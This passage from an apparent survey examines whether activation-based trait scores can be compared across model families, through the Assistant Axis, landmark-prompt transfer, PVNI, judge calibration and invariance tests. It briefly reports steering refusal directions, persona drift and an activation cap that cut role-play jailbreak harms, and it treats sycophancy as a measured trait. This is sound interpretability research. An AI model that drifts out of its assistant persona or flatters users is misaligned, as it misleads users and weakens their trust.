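In all three models, the first component runs from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like evaluator and consultant. The default assistant character lies almost at the end of this component, within 3% of the full range of roles. On the other leading components, it lies well inside the range. The second component runs from collective beings (swarm, hive) to individuals (teenager, amateur) in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic roles in Gemma. Comparing scores on the second component across all three models would therefore mean comparing different traits.

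The first component is good evidence of a shared structure, since three companies trained these models separately, but it doesn't show that the models' units are equal. Suppose a ghost, a tutor and a consultant have values of −0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 in one model and −0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 in another. The correlation is exactly 1, because each value in the second model is half the value in the first plus 0.1. Yet the consultant scores higher in the first model and the ghost scores higher in the second. Neither difference means that one model plays the role more like an assistant.

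For their other experiments, the researchers used a direction they call the Assistant Axis. It is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average activation of the fully played roles. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. They recommend the axis over the first component for new models, because the main variation between roles might not concern the assistant in every model.

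The two ends of the axis also differ between models. When the researchers steered away from the assistant, Qwen tended to claim to be human, with a birthplace and years of experience. Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters, and Llama took on human and nonhuman characters equally often. A low score therefore reflects different behaviour in each model.

### Base models and drifting conversations

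The axis seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. The researchers ran the base version of Gemma on role-play replies written by the chat version and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat version, and each role's vector was nearly identical in the two versions (cosine above 0.99). This comparison is easier than one between families because the two versions share most of their weights and, in this test, were given the same text.

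The researchers then took the axes from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added them to the activations of the base models, and had the base models complete phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end produced completions that described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Self-descriptions became more agreeable in both models, but Gemma's also became less extraverted and less neurotic, while Llama's became less open to experience. Steering along the axis thus seems to change different secondary traits in each model, so a difference between the two models' scores could partly reflect openness or extraversion.

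All three chat models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when helping with code or writing, and drifted away from it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Another model played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, for up to 15 turns, and the pattern was the same with each of three different models as the user. The latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in a reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply.

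These results support the claim that therapy causes more drift than coding in each model, but they don't support ranking the models by how far they drift, because a fall of 10 points may be large in one model and small in another. The researchers set the threshold for their safety measure separately for each model. The measure stops an activation from falling below the 25th percentile of that model's scores on the axis. With the best settings, it reduced harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without harming performance on other tasks.

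### Landmark prompts as shared coordinates

The Assistant Axis study computes components separately for each model and then compares them. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) goes further by transferring a trait direction from one model family to another. It uses 300 landmark prompts, called anchors, from 15 sets of test questions on subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics, film reviews and safety. The method has four steps.

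1. Run the landmark prompts through each model and take the activation at each prompt's last token, a₁ to a₃₀₀. Subtract their mean μ and scale each result to length one:

   âᵢ = (aᵢ − μ)/‖aᵢ − μ‖

2. Fit a trait direction v in each source model as a difference of means. Describe v by its cosine similarity with every landmark:

   uᵢ = âᵢ · v/‖v‖

3. Average these lists of 300 numbers over the source models to get a shared list, ū.

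4. In a new model, run only the landmark prompts and rebuild a direction from that model's own landmarks:

   v_new = ū₁â₁ + ū₂â₂ + … + ū₃₀₀â₃₀₀

A researcher can score the new model's prompts for the trait without any examples of the trait from that model. For each prompt, the researcher subtracts the landmark mean from the activation, scales the result to length one and takes its dot product with every landmark. This gives the prompt 300 coordinates, which the researcher can compare with ū or pass to a classifier trained on the source models.

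A two-dimensional example with four landmarks shows how the method handles scale and rotation. In model A, the landmarks after subtracting the mean are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the sycophancy direction is (0.6, 0.8). The direction's coordinates relative to these landmarks are 0.6, −0.6, 0.8 and −0.8. Model B has the same arrangement rotated a quarter turn counterclockwise and ten times as large, so its landmarks are (0, 10), (0, −10), (−10, 0) and (10, 0). Using A's coordinates with B's landmarks gives the direction (−0.8, 0.6), which is A's direction after the same quarter turn, as it should be.

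The rebuilt direction is exact here because the landmarks are spread evenly. If three times as many landmarks lay along the first axis as along the second, the direction rebuilt in model A would be about (0.91, 0.41), which is 29 degrees off. Uneven landmarks also distort similarity. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have a true cosine of −0.28, but their similarity would be 0.26 in coordinates based on these uneven landmarks.

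### How well the landmarks work

Kim and Han tested ten traits in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B. Directions for the same trait had an average similarity of 0.79 among the first four models, but only 0.19 between Gemma and the others. To test detection, they trained classifiers on the landmark coordinates of four models and applied them to the fifth, repeating this for each model. The average AUC was 0.95 when the held-out model was one of the first four and 0.74 when it was Gemma. The table gives the lowest and highest similarity between pairs of models for six of the ten traits.

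| Trait | Similarity among the four | Similarity with Gemma | AUC, average of the four | AUC, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.87 to 0.94 | 0.23 to 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.91 to 0.97 | 0.62 to 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Toxicity | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.21 to 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Sycophancy | 0.75 to 0.89 | 0.04 to 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Factual questions | 0.71 to 0.93 | −0.14 to −0.11 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
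| Science | 0.41 to 0.72 | −0.11 to −0.03 | 0.94 | 0.56 |

It is unclear why Gemma differs. Long activations alone cannot be the reason, because the coordinates remove length. Qwen2.5-7B also has long activations, yet it matches the other models. The Assistant Axis study used a larger Gemma model and found a similar pattern, with close agreement on one component and little on the third.

Steering with the rebuilt directions changes the trait. Kim and Han rebuilt a refusal direction in Mistral from the other four models and added it at strengths from −5 to 5. On XSTest, a set of prompts for testing refusals, the share of replies that a safety classifier marked as safe rose from 54% to 100%. A direction fitted in Mistral itself raised it from 39% to 94%, and a random direction from 86% to 88%. But for sentiment, the rebuilt direction had less than half the effect of Mistral's own (0.23 compared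 with 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1). The same strength produced different amounts of change even though both directions had length one and steered the same model.

### What a high similarity leaves open

Some of the similarity may come from the choice of example texts. The "toxicity" direction contrasts toxic online comments with news articles, and the "factual" direction contrasts an exam on many subjects with a survey of opinions. These directions could be similar across models because the models all distinguish types of text, such as comments and news. Refusal, sycophancy and sentiment are better tests because, for each trait, both kinds of example come from the same dataset.

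The landmarks may also contribute. They include problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics dataset that also supplied the examples for the mathematics direction, although no prompt appears in both. If the landmarks vary mainly between mathematics and ordinary prose, any two directions that involve this difference will look alike, as in the example with uneven landmarks. Comparing mismatched traits, such as sycophancy in Llama with sentiment in Qwen, would show how much of the 0.79 is specific to the trait.

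Kim and Han also chose each model's layer to maximise the similarity between families, so 0.79 is optimistic. They tried seven depths and chose layer 12 of 32 in Llama but layer 21 of 28 in Qwen. The detection results depend less on this choice. When they used the same relative depth in all five models, the average AUC was 0.90 halfway through the models and 0.907 slightly later, within 0.003 of the result with the chosen layers. It fell to 0.83 only near the start.

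More basically, the coordinates discard magnitude. Scaling v to length one removes the distance between the two groups of examples, so a model in which sycophantic and frank texts lie far apart gets the same coordinates as one in which they nearly coincide. Subtracting each model's own mean also removes that model's average level, as standardising within each model does.

Kim and Han's coordinates discard an activation's distance from the model's average, which may indicate how much of a trait is present. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) tested the effect of removing a different quantity, the activation's total length. A classifier that distinguished true from false answers in Llama-3.1-8B was right 80.4% of the time with ordinary activations, 80.6% with activations scaled to length one and 51.5% with length alone. Results for Gemma on four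 tasks were similar. Removing total length therefore did little harm in these tests, but that doesn't show that discarding distance from the average is harmless too.

The AUC of 0.95 does not establish whether scores can be compared across model families. It comes from the trained classifiers, so it does not measure how well the averaged direction works as a score. As in comparisons between prompts, AUC also stays the same when all of a model's scores are shifted or stretched.

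Gemma's results suggest that such shifts occur. Kim and Han also trained a classifier to decide which of the ten traits a prompt belonged to. Gemma's toxic comments had an AUC of 0.93 against news articles, but this classifier labelled none of them as toxicity. For mathematics, the AUC was 0.97, but the classifier labelled only 1% of the prompts correctly. Its overall accuracy was 16% for Gemma, compared with 83% for the other four models and 10% by chance. Telling ten traits apart is a different task from separating two groups, but a shift in Gemma's coordinates would produce both results, because it would preserve the order of scores within each trait but misplace the boundaries between traits.

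### Comparisons that survive

The angle between two directions in the same model does not depend on the scale or rotation of the model's activations, so researchers can compare such angles across families. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) compares a direction for abstaining when a question has no good answer with one for refusing harmful requests. The cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and was highest in Gemma. If the example texts bring out the same traits in each model, these differences would mean that the two traits overlap more in some models than in others.

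The order of scores across the same prompts can also be compared. If three conversations score 2, 5 and 9 in one model and 40, 41 and 300 in another, the order is the same in both, whatever the units. This indicates agreement about the trait only if each direction tracks that trait, with higher scores for more of it, and the prompts have no large offsets of their own. Two models can share such offsets. If medical subject matter raises sycophancy scores in both, their orderings will be more alike regardless of how sycophantic the replies are. It also matters whether the models read the same finished replies or write their own. If they write their own, the scores may differ because the replies differ, as well as because the models represent them differently.

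A standardised contrast keeps some information about size. It is the difference between a model's average scores in two conditions, divided by the standard deviation of its scores on a reference set. This removes the arbitrary scale c, and also the intercept if it is the same in both conditions. For example, moving from coding to therapy might lower the score by 30 points in model A, where the standard deviation is 10, and by 0.8 points in model B, where it is 0.2. The drops are 3 and 4 standard deviations, so B drifts further relative to its usual variation.

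We can conclude that B drifts further in absolute terms only if the trait varies equally in both reference sets and the scores are equally reliable. Suppose there is no measurement error, and the trait's standard deviation is 1 unit in A and half a unit in B. Then A's drift of 3 standard deviations is 3 units, while B's drift of 4 standard deviations is only 2 units. Using the same reference prompts for both models does not guarantee equal variation, because one model may answer all of them in much the same way while the other adapts to each user.

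None of these comparisons can establish that Qwen is more sycophantic than Llama on average. Comparing average levels requires scalar invariance, and activations alone cannot separate a model's average sycophancy from its intercept. Evidence for the claim has to come from something the two models have in common outside their activations, such as the text they write.

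## Can observed behaviour supply a common scale?

Researchers can compare two models' replies even when the models' activations have no common coordinates. A person or a judge model can rate the sycophancy of Llama's and Qwen's replies on the same scale from 0 to 100. Researchers can then interpret a projection score from either model by the rating it predicts.

### Calibration and differential prediction

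To calibrate scores in this way, a researcher collects projections and ratings for the same replies and fits a separate line in each group:

rating = a + b × s + error

If two models have the same a and b, a given score predicts the same rating in both. If they don't, the score shows differential prediction. The term comes from employment and admissions testing, where one test score may forecast different performance in two groups of applicants. Suppose the lines for sycophancy are

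model A: rating = 10 + 8s

model B: rating = 30 + 2s

A score of 5 predicts a rating of 50 in A and 40 in B, but a score of 2 predicts 26 in A and 34 in B. A reply from B needs a score of 10 for a predicted rating of 50.

The lines also carry information about the measurement model. If s = α + λξ and the rating is γ + δξ, leaving out errors, then

rating = (γ − δα/λ) + (δ/λ)s

If the judge scores both models the same way, γ and δ are the same for both, so any difference in slopes must come from the loadings. In the example, B's slope is a quarter of A's, so B's loading is four times as large.

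Noise complicates this because it pulls the best prediction towards each model's own average, as in the earlier example of two replies with the same score from different groups. Two models can therefore have different lines even if the score works identically in both. Averaging many replies for each prompt before fitting the lines reduces the problem. The researcher must also hold the topic fixed, since a score can follow behaviour across topics but not within them, as in the gambling study.

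Ratings for both models are enough to compare their average sycophancy, so the projections add nothing to that comparison. Calibration is useful for replies that nobody has rated, and for predicting a reply before the model writes it.

### How PVNI turns projections into trait scores

*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* proposes Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), which needs ratings only at the two ends of a scale. The model answers open-ended questions under three instructions, one to show a trait, one to avoid it and one that is neutral. GPT-4.1-mini rates only the first two sets of answers, from 0 to 100. PVNI then estimates the rating of the neutral answers from activations.

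Let m⁺, m⁻ and m⁰ be the average activations under the three instructions, and r⁺ and r⁻ the average ratings at the two poles. Then

w = (m⁰ − m⁻) · (m⁺ − m⁻) / ‖m⁺ − m⁻‖²

PVNI score = r⁻ + w(r⁺ − r⁻)

The weight w is how far the neutral answers lie from one pole score to the other, expressed as a fraction, as in ordinary interpolation. PVNI clips w, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. In the earlier three-entry example, the new answer was two-thirds of the way from frank to sycophantic. If the judge rated the frank pole 10 and the sycophantic pole 70, the new answer's PVNI score would be 10 + 2/3 × 60 = 50.

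Rating the poles is better than assuming that they are equal. In the earlier case, two models' low poles both have 0 units of sycophancy, while their high poles have 4 and 10. A reply with 2 units is at 0.5 on the first model's scale and 0.2 on the second's. If the judge rates ξ units as 10 + 8ξ, both low poles receive 10 and the high poles receive 42 and 90. PVNI then gives the reply 26 in both models (10 + 0.5 × 32 and 10 + 0.2 × 80).

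The researchers tested PVNI on the Big Five traits in three models, using ten sets of questions and then ten rewordings of the pole instructions. They compared it with two questionnaires and with direct judging of the model's free-form answers. PVNI had the smallest standard deviation for every trait in every model, under both kinds of change. Its advantage over direct judging was negligible for agreeableness in Qwen (0.68 against 0.69) but large for extraversion. The table shows two traits across the sets of questions, with standard deviations in brackets.

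| Model | Extraversion, direct | Extraversion, PVNI | Neuroticism, direct | Neuroticism, PVNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.8 (15.3) | 42.9 (2.5) | 28.8 (2.9) | 36.5 (0.8) |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.3 (4.4) | 51.0 (1.3) | 12.1 (3.1) | 32.1 (1.1) |
| Mistral-7B | 37.0 (24.9) | 60.2 (5.9) | 15.2 (5.0) | 35.2 (1.4) |

### Why stable scores may still not be comparable

The two methods put the models in opposite orders on extraversion, with Qwen first under direct judging and last under PVNI. Direct judging barely separates Llama from Mistral, but its 20-point gap between Qwen and Llama is too large for the choice of questions to explain. At least one of the two orders is therefore wrong. PVNI's small standard deviations don't show which, because they only measure how much a model's scores vary when the prompts are reworded. An error that raised all of Mistral's scores by 15 points would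 not change their standard deviation.

Part of the stability may come from the poles. For Qwen with English prompts, the researchers report both pole ratings:

| Trait | Low pole | High pole | Midpoint | PVNI score | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 69.5 | 98.0 | 83.8 | 83.4 | 0.49 |
| Conscientiousness | 74.0 | 99.0 | 86.5 | 87.6 | 0.54 |
| Extraversion | 15.0 | 75.5 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 0.46 |
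| Agreeableness | 80.5 | 98.5 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 0.72 |
| Neuroticism | 14.0 | 64.5 | 39.3 | 36.6 | 0.45 |

Every PVNI score lies within four points of the midpoint between the judge's ratings of the two poles, which is calculated without activations. As evidence of validity, the researchers report that Qwen's five PVNI scores correlate at 0.948 with its direct ratings. The five midpoints correlate with the same ratings at 0.947, so most of that agreement comes from the pole ratings. The correlation is also across traits within one model, so it wouldn't support a comparison between models.

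The activations do make a difference in one test. When the researchers wrote the pole prompts in Chinese, the midpoints moved by up to 2.3 points, but no PVNI score moved by more than 0.4. The weights evidently compensated for the change in the poles, as they should.

PVNI also assumes that ratings rise linearly with projections between the two poles. If so, the ratings of the directly judged answers should fall at about the same fraction of the way between the poles as the activations do. For agreeableness in Qwen, the fractions are close, at 0.71 for ratings and 0.72 for activations. They are 0.72 and 0.46 for extraversion, and 0.29 and 0.45 for neuroticism. The extraversion comparison is rough because those ratings varied a lot between question sets, but the neuroticism ratings did not. The theoretical argument for PVNI assumes linearity only for small changes in the activation, whereas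 the poles are as far apart as instructions can push them.

Unequal pole prompts affect the scores again if the judge's rating doesn't rise linearly with the trait. Suppose the rating stops rising at 6 units of sycophancy, where it is 58. The second model's high pole, with 10 units, then receives 58 instead of 90, so the same reply with 2 units gets 10 + 0.2 × 48 = 19.6 in that model but still 26 in the first. Weak pole prompts also limit the range of possible scores. Qwen's agreeableness was rated 80.5 even under instructions to avoid it, and because of the clipping, its PVNI score could not have fallen below 80.5 whatever the activations were.

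The neutral activation may not lie between the poles. In Sun and Zhang's economic games, altruism scores with no prompt were about the same as scores under selfish prompts, so w would be near zero. If noise moved w between −0.1 and 0.1, clipping would set the negative values to zero and raise the average. The neutral activation may also lie far from the line through the poles. With poles at (0, 0) and (10, 0), a neutral activation at (5, 20) has w = 0.5, the same as one at the midpoint (5, 0). This is plausible because the model is playing a character at both poles, and the Assistant Axis study found the default assistant near one end of the main axis along which characters vary.

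### Human correlations as an outside standard

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, used people's questionnaire answers to compare internal and behavioural measures across models. The answers came from 272 Taiwanese university students who had completed seven questionnaires in Traditional Chinese, with 114 items and 16 subscales on topics such as empathy, loneliness and life satisfaction. They gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to answer the others as that student would. They repeated this for every student and questionnaire in 14 variants of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Half of the variants were base models and half were instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests).

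The researchers then correlated the subscales across students and regressed the model's correlations on the human ones. A slope of 1 means the model reproduces the size of the human correlations. With a slope of 1.5 and no offset, two subscales that correlate at 0.4 in people would correlate at 0.6 in the model's answers. Larger models tended to have slopes above 1, which means their answers exaggerated the human correlations.

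Some exaggeration is expected because measurement error weakens correlations in the human data. After a correction for this, the slopes for whole questionnaires were still 1.19 to 1.39 in models with at least 7 billion weights. With all 16 subscales, the corrected slopes were 0.62 to 0.92, which would mean the models understate the correlations. Hsu and colleagues attribute the lower slopes to unreliable two-item subscales. When they kept only the five most reliable subscales, the slopes were 1.22 to 1.36.

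To see whether the same pattern was present inside the models, they recorded the activation just before each answer in nine of them. They then fitted a probe to predict the student's answer from that activation, using ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. They tested the probe on students it had not been fitted to and processed its predictions in the same way as the model's own answers.

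| Model | Probe slope | Behavioural slope |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, instruction-tuned | 1.47 | 0.52 |
| Llama 1B, instruction-tuned | 1.44 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3B, instruction-tuned | 1.38 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3B, instruction-tuned | 1.63 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction-tuned | 1.65 | 1.41 |
| Llama 8B, base | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 1.70 | 1.35 |
| Qwen 14B, base | 1.70 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 14B, instruction-tuned | 1.77 | 1.53 |

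The probe slopes range from 1.38 to 1.77 and the behavioural slopes from 0.52 to 1.53. Llama 3B and Qwen 7B have almost the same probe slope, 1.63 and 1.65, but behavioural slopes of 0.85 and 1.41. This resembles differential prediction, since nearly equal internal measurements go with quite different behaviour. But it doesn't test projection scores directly, because the slopes describe how strongly traits go together across 272 simulated people, and the probe is a regression, not a projection onto a trait direction.

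The probe itself also produces part of the pattern. Hsu and colleagues built artificial activations from the human correlations, so that the true slope was 1, and ran the same analysis. It returned slopes of about 1.03 to 1.11 with little noise and 1.39 to 1.56 with a lot. Noisier activations therefore make a model appear to exaggerate more. After an estimate of this inflation was subtracted from each model's slope, the remainders ranged from −0.09 for Qwen 3B to +0.66 for Qwen 14B, both instruction-tuned. They still correlated with the behavioural slopes, at 0.88. The noise estimates came from a separate analysis, so the individual remainders are approximate.

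The apparent loss between activations and behaviour also depends on how the two are recorded. The probe predicts fractions, but the models had to answer in whole numbers. When the researchers rounded the probe's predictions, its average slope fell from 1.60 to 0.71, below the behavioural average of 1.01. The activations do carry information about individual students, since swapping them between students in Llama 8B cut the probe slope from 1.70 to 0.25.

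Another part of the study is more relevant to projection scores. Hsu and colleagues computed a direction for each subscale, much as in the persona-vector method, by subtracting average activations under a profile with the lowest possible answers from those under a profile with the highest. They checked whether subscales that correlate in people have directions with a high cosine similarity. In the instruction-tuned models, the match was 0.66 for Qwen 14B, 0.42 for Qwen 7B and 0.37 for Llama 8B. No base model exceeded 0.14, with 0.13 for Qwen 14B and −0.06 for Llama 8B.

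Yet those two base models reproduced the human correlations in their answers, and probes recovered the information from them about as well as from the tuned versions. A researcher who projected both versions onto such directions might conclude that the base model lacks traits it does express. Across the 14 variants, those with a better match tended to have a higher behavioural slope (correlation 0.68). The correlation was 0.90 among the instruction-tuned models and 0.17 among the base models, but with seven in each group, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.064).

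### When ratings and choices disagree

Calibration requires knowing which behaviour to predict. For each reply, Sun and Zhang measured the projection onto their unscaled altruism direction, a judge's rating of altruism, and the model's choice, such as how many dollars it gave away. They sampled 50 replies for each of six games under five altruistic prompts, five selfish prompts and no prompt. Ratings and projections rose and fell together across both prompts and games, which supports calibrating one against the other.

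Steering changed the ratings and the choices to different degrees. In the dictator game, where the model divides $100 with someone who has no say, steering at a strength of 3 raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55. In a game about compensating someone for a loss, the rating tripled between strengths of 0 and 5, while the payment rose by only half. Oddly, when steered away from altruism beyond a strength of −2, the model offered more money in two of the games.

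Ratings and choices conflicted more sharply for a forgiveness direction. Stronger steering raised the ratings in every game, but it made the model's choices less forgiving in trust games after a betrayal. In its replies, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence and recommended sending a small sum, around $30, as a careful first step. A higher forgiveness score would therefore predict more forgiveness if calibrated against ratings, but less if calibrated against money. These conflicts appeared under steering, which can push activations outside their normal range, so they may be rarer in ordinary replies.

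Dollars are the same unit in every model, but they capture only part of what people mean by forgiveness. Ratings cover more, but they depend on the judge. In this study, GPT-4.1-mini filtered the examples used to fit the directions, rated the replies and extracted the choices, so an error in how it assesses altruism could affect all three measures.

### Are judges comparable across traits and models?

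Each judge has its own intercept and loading. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) models these as one number for the judge's general leaning and another for how strongly it responds to differences between answers. If a single judge rates two models and is 20 points too strict with both, the difference between their scores is still correct, but a bias that varies with the model distorts that difference.

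Judges differ greatly in strictness. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each model's grades had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with human grades, but the models' average grades differed by up to 219 points. Switching to another version of a judge, or in one case to the next generation from the same company, changed the average by up to 133 points. A proportional shift on PVNI's scale would be 13 points, more than the 8 or 9 points between Llama's extraversion score and that of either other model.

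Calibrating on 30 to 100 human-graded essays removed most of the error that calibration can remove, but each judge's disagreements about particular essays remained. Repeating the same judge's grading made its scores more stable but not more accurate, and PVNI's stability tests have the same limitation. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* acknowledges that its absolute scores can reflect the judge's preferences, and claims lower variance rather than calibration that holds for any judge.

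Judges can also stretch part of the scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (*Rating the Raters*, 2026) asked nine models ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments and compared the results with a scale built from human answers. The order of the comments was similar (correlation 0.916), but at the severe end the models had a much higher threshold for agreeing that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. If judges treat "evil" replies the same way, equal steps in the trait will not produce equal steps in the rating, and PVNI's straight line will bend near the high pole.

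The main evidence across traits comes from Contreras (2026), *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Three judge models rated 2,500 replies from 25 models on five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of the replies. When ratings were averaged for each model, the correlation between the judges' and the people's averages was 0.63 for guardedness, 0.59 for responsiveness, 0.55 for boldness, 0.53 for verbosity and 0.25 for deference. Some of the difference between traits comes from noise in the human ratings. Correcting for that noise with Contreras's reliability figures would raise the correlation to about 0.95 for verbosity but only about 0.45 for deference. A judge model may therefore be a good substitute for human raters on one trait and a poor one on another.

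The judges' verbosity ratings followed word count much more closely than people's did (0.87 compared with 0.44). Contreras treats this as a known bias of judge models towards surface features, but the same allowance for noise would raise the human figure to about 0.79, so noise may explain most of the gap.

Estimating a judge's strictness on each trait does not give the traits a common zero, and neither does common-person equating. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) estimates strictness separately for each judge and each aspect of a summary. It can do so only because its model assigns every summary one overall quality, and sycophancy and honesty have no such shared quantity.

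For comparisons between models, the most important bias depends on which model wrote the reply, such as a judge's preference for its own style. In psychometric terms, this is DIF in the judge. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) leaves self-preference and similar biases to future work on DIF. Contreras avoided the most obvious form by never letting a judge rate models from its own company, but that doesn't help if judges from different companies have the same preferences. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's, which could mean that judges and models share an idea of a good assistant that people don't. The difference was significant in a single test (p = 0.042), and Contreras regards it as suggestive.

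Adding more judges does little about errors they have in common. If each pair of judges has errors that correlate at ρ, then n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges amounted to only 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes on three sets of questions about language and inference, which corresponds to a ρ between 0.43 and 0.49. Measured by how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, it was worth 2.3 to 3.75 human labels per question, and an unlimited number of similar judges would raise that to no more than about 4. These were questions with fixed answer options, so the figures for trait ratings may differ. But if every judge rates one model's style five points too warm, a larger panel will only report those five points with more confidence. To find the error, researchers need people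 to rate a sample of replies from each model.

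## How can comparability be tested?

Raters can tell which of two models' replies are more sycophantic. To test whether the models' projection scores are also comparable, a researcher has to check that the scores depend on the trait in the same way in both models. Psychologists have standard tests for this, called invariance tests, but nobody seems to have published one for projection scores. The closest study, by Hsu and colleagues, compared how scores on seven questionnaires correlate with one another in their probes' predictions and in the models' answers. Correlations stay the same if every score on a questionnaire rises by ten points, so they can't show whether score levels are comparable.

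### A study of one trait in two models

Suppose a researcher wants to compare sycophancy in models A and B. She writes 1,600 personas to use as cases. Each describes a character and includes an instruction that sets sycophancy at one of several levels, from correcting every mistake to never contradicting the user. The standard analysis requires separate cases in each group, so she randomly assigns 800 to each model. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* reviews simulations in which 800 cases gave adequate power under a strict criterion, while 400 were enough to detect only large failures of invariance.

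Writing 160 characters for each model and using each at five strengths would be less work, but versions of the same character resemble each other. Didenko and colleagues cite the standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of cases by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of versions of each character and ρ is the correlation between them. With five versions and a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so 800 cases would count as only about 267 independent ones.

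Every persona answers the same 12 test prompts, each in a new conversation. In each model, the researcher fits a sycophancy direction to separate texts, projects each reply's average activation onto it, and divides the result by the model's average activation length. This gives each persona 12 indicators of sycophancy. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* (Fischer and Karl, 2019) recommends at least three for each latent trait. With 12, the researcher can drop faulty ones. People also rate a sample of the replies for sycophancy without knowing which model wrote them.

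Ha and colleagues used part of this design when they gave all their personas the same 200 inputs and compared each persona with a neutral one. But they averaged the projections over the inputs, and an invariance test requires a separate score for each prompt.

The table below shows invented data for five of the prompts. Each figure is an average over many personas, without random error.

| Prompt | A, weak instruction | A, medium | A, strong | B, weak | B, medium | B, strong |
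|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Business plan | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Essay | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Medical question | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Political opinion | 1 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Average | 1.0 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 |

Averaged over all three strengths, A scores 3.8 and B scores 4.0, so B looks slightly more sycophantic.

### Multi-group factor analysis

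The most common test fits the measurement model, s = α + λξ + ε, to every prompt in both language models at once, in three steps. The configural step uses one latent trait to explain the correlations between prompts, but lets each language model have its own loadings (λ) and intercepts (α). The metric step makes the loadings equal across the language models and lets the trait's variance differ. The scalar step also makes the intercepts equal and lets the trait's mean differ.

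With 12 prompts, the two groups give 180 means, variances and covariances in total. The three versions have 72, 61 and 50 unknowns. If the loadings and intercepts are equal in both groups, the second and third versions will fit almost as well as the first, despite having fewer unknowns.

A high correlation between the prompts is not enough for the first step. Contreras notes that when Sühr and colleagues gave language models a personality test, the usual measure of internal consistency could be acceptable even though the five-trait model fit the data very badly.

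In the invented data, the metric step fails because of the political prompt. Between the weak and the strong instruction, A's scores rise by 4, 8, 4, 4 and 8 points, in the order of the table, and B's rise by 2, 4, 2, 2 and 8. Four of B's increases are half of A's, which could mean that the instructions vary sycophancy half as much in B as in A. But on the political prompt both models' scores rise by 8, so if the other four prompts have the same loadings in A and B, the political prompt's loading must differ between them.

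The medical prompt passes the metric step but fails the scalar step. Under the weak instruction, it scores 6 points higher in B than in A, while each of the other four prompts has the same score in both.

### How much change in fit is too much?

Real data never fit perfectly, so the researcher needs a limit on how much worse the fit may become. The traditional chi-square test checks whether the loss of fit is larger than chance would produce. In a large sample, it rejects invariance over trivial differences, so most researchers look at changes in three other measures. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 for a perfect fit and falls as fit worsens. The other two, RMSEA and SRMR, rise as fit worsens. RMSEA measures misfit adjusted for the model's complexity, and SRMR measures the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations.

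The usual limits on changes in model fit come from simulations in *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (Chen, 2007). *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* (Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) gives them for samples above 300. Metric invariance fails if CFI falls by more than 0.01 and either RMSEA rises by more than 0.015 or SRMR rises by more than 0.03. For scalar invariance, the SRMR limit is 0.01 and the other limits are the same.

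Other researchers set different limits. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008) found that a limit of 0.002 on the change in CFI worked well in their simulations. Some researchers relax the limit for loadings to 0.02 when there are more than ten groups. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* concludes from earlier research that the common limits "do not generalize well".

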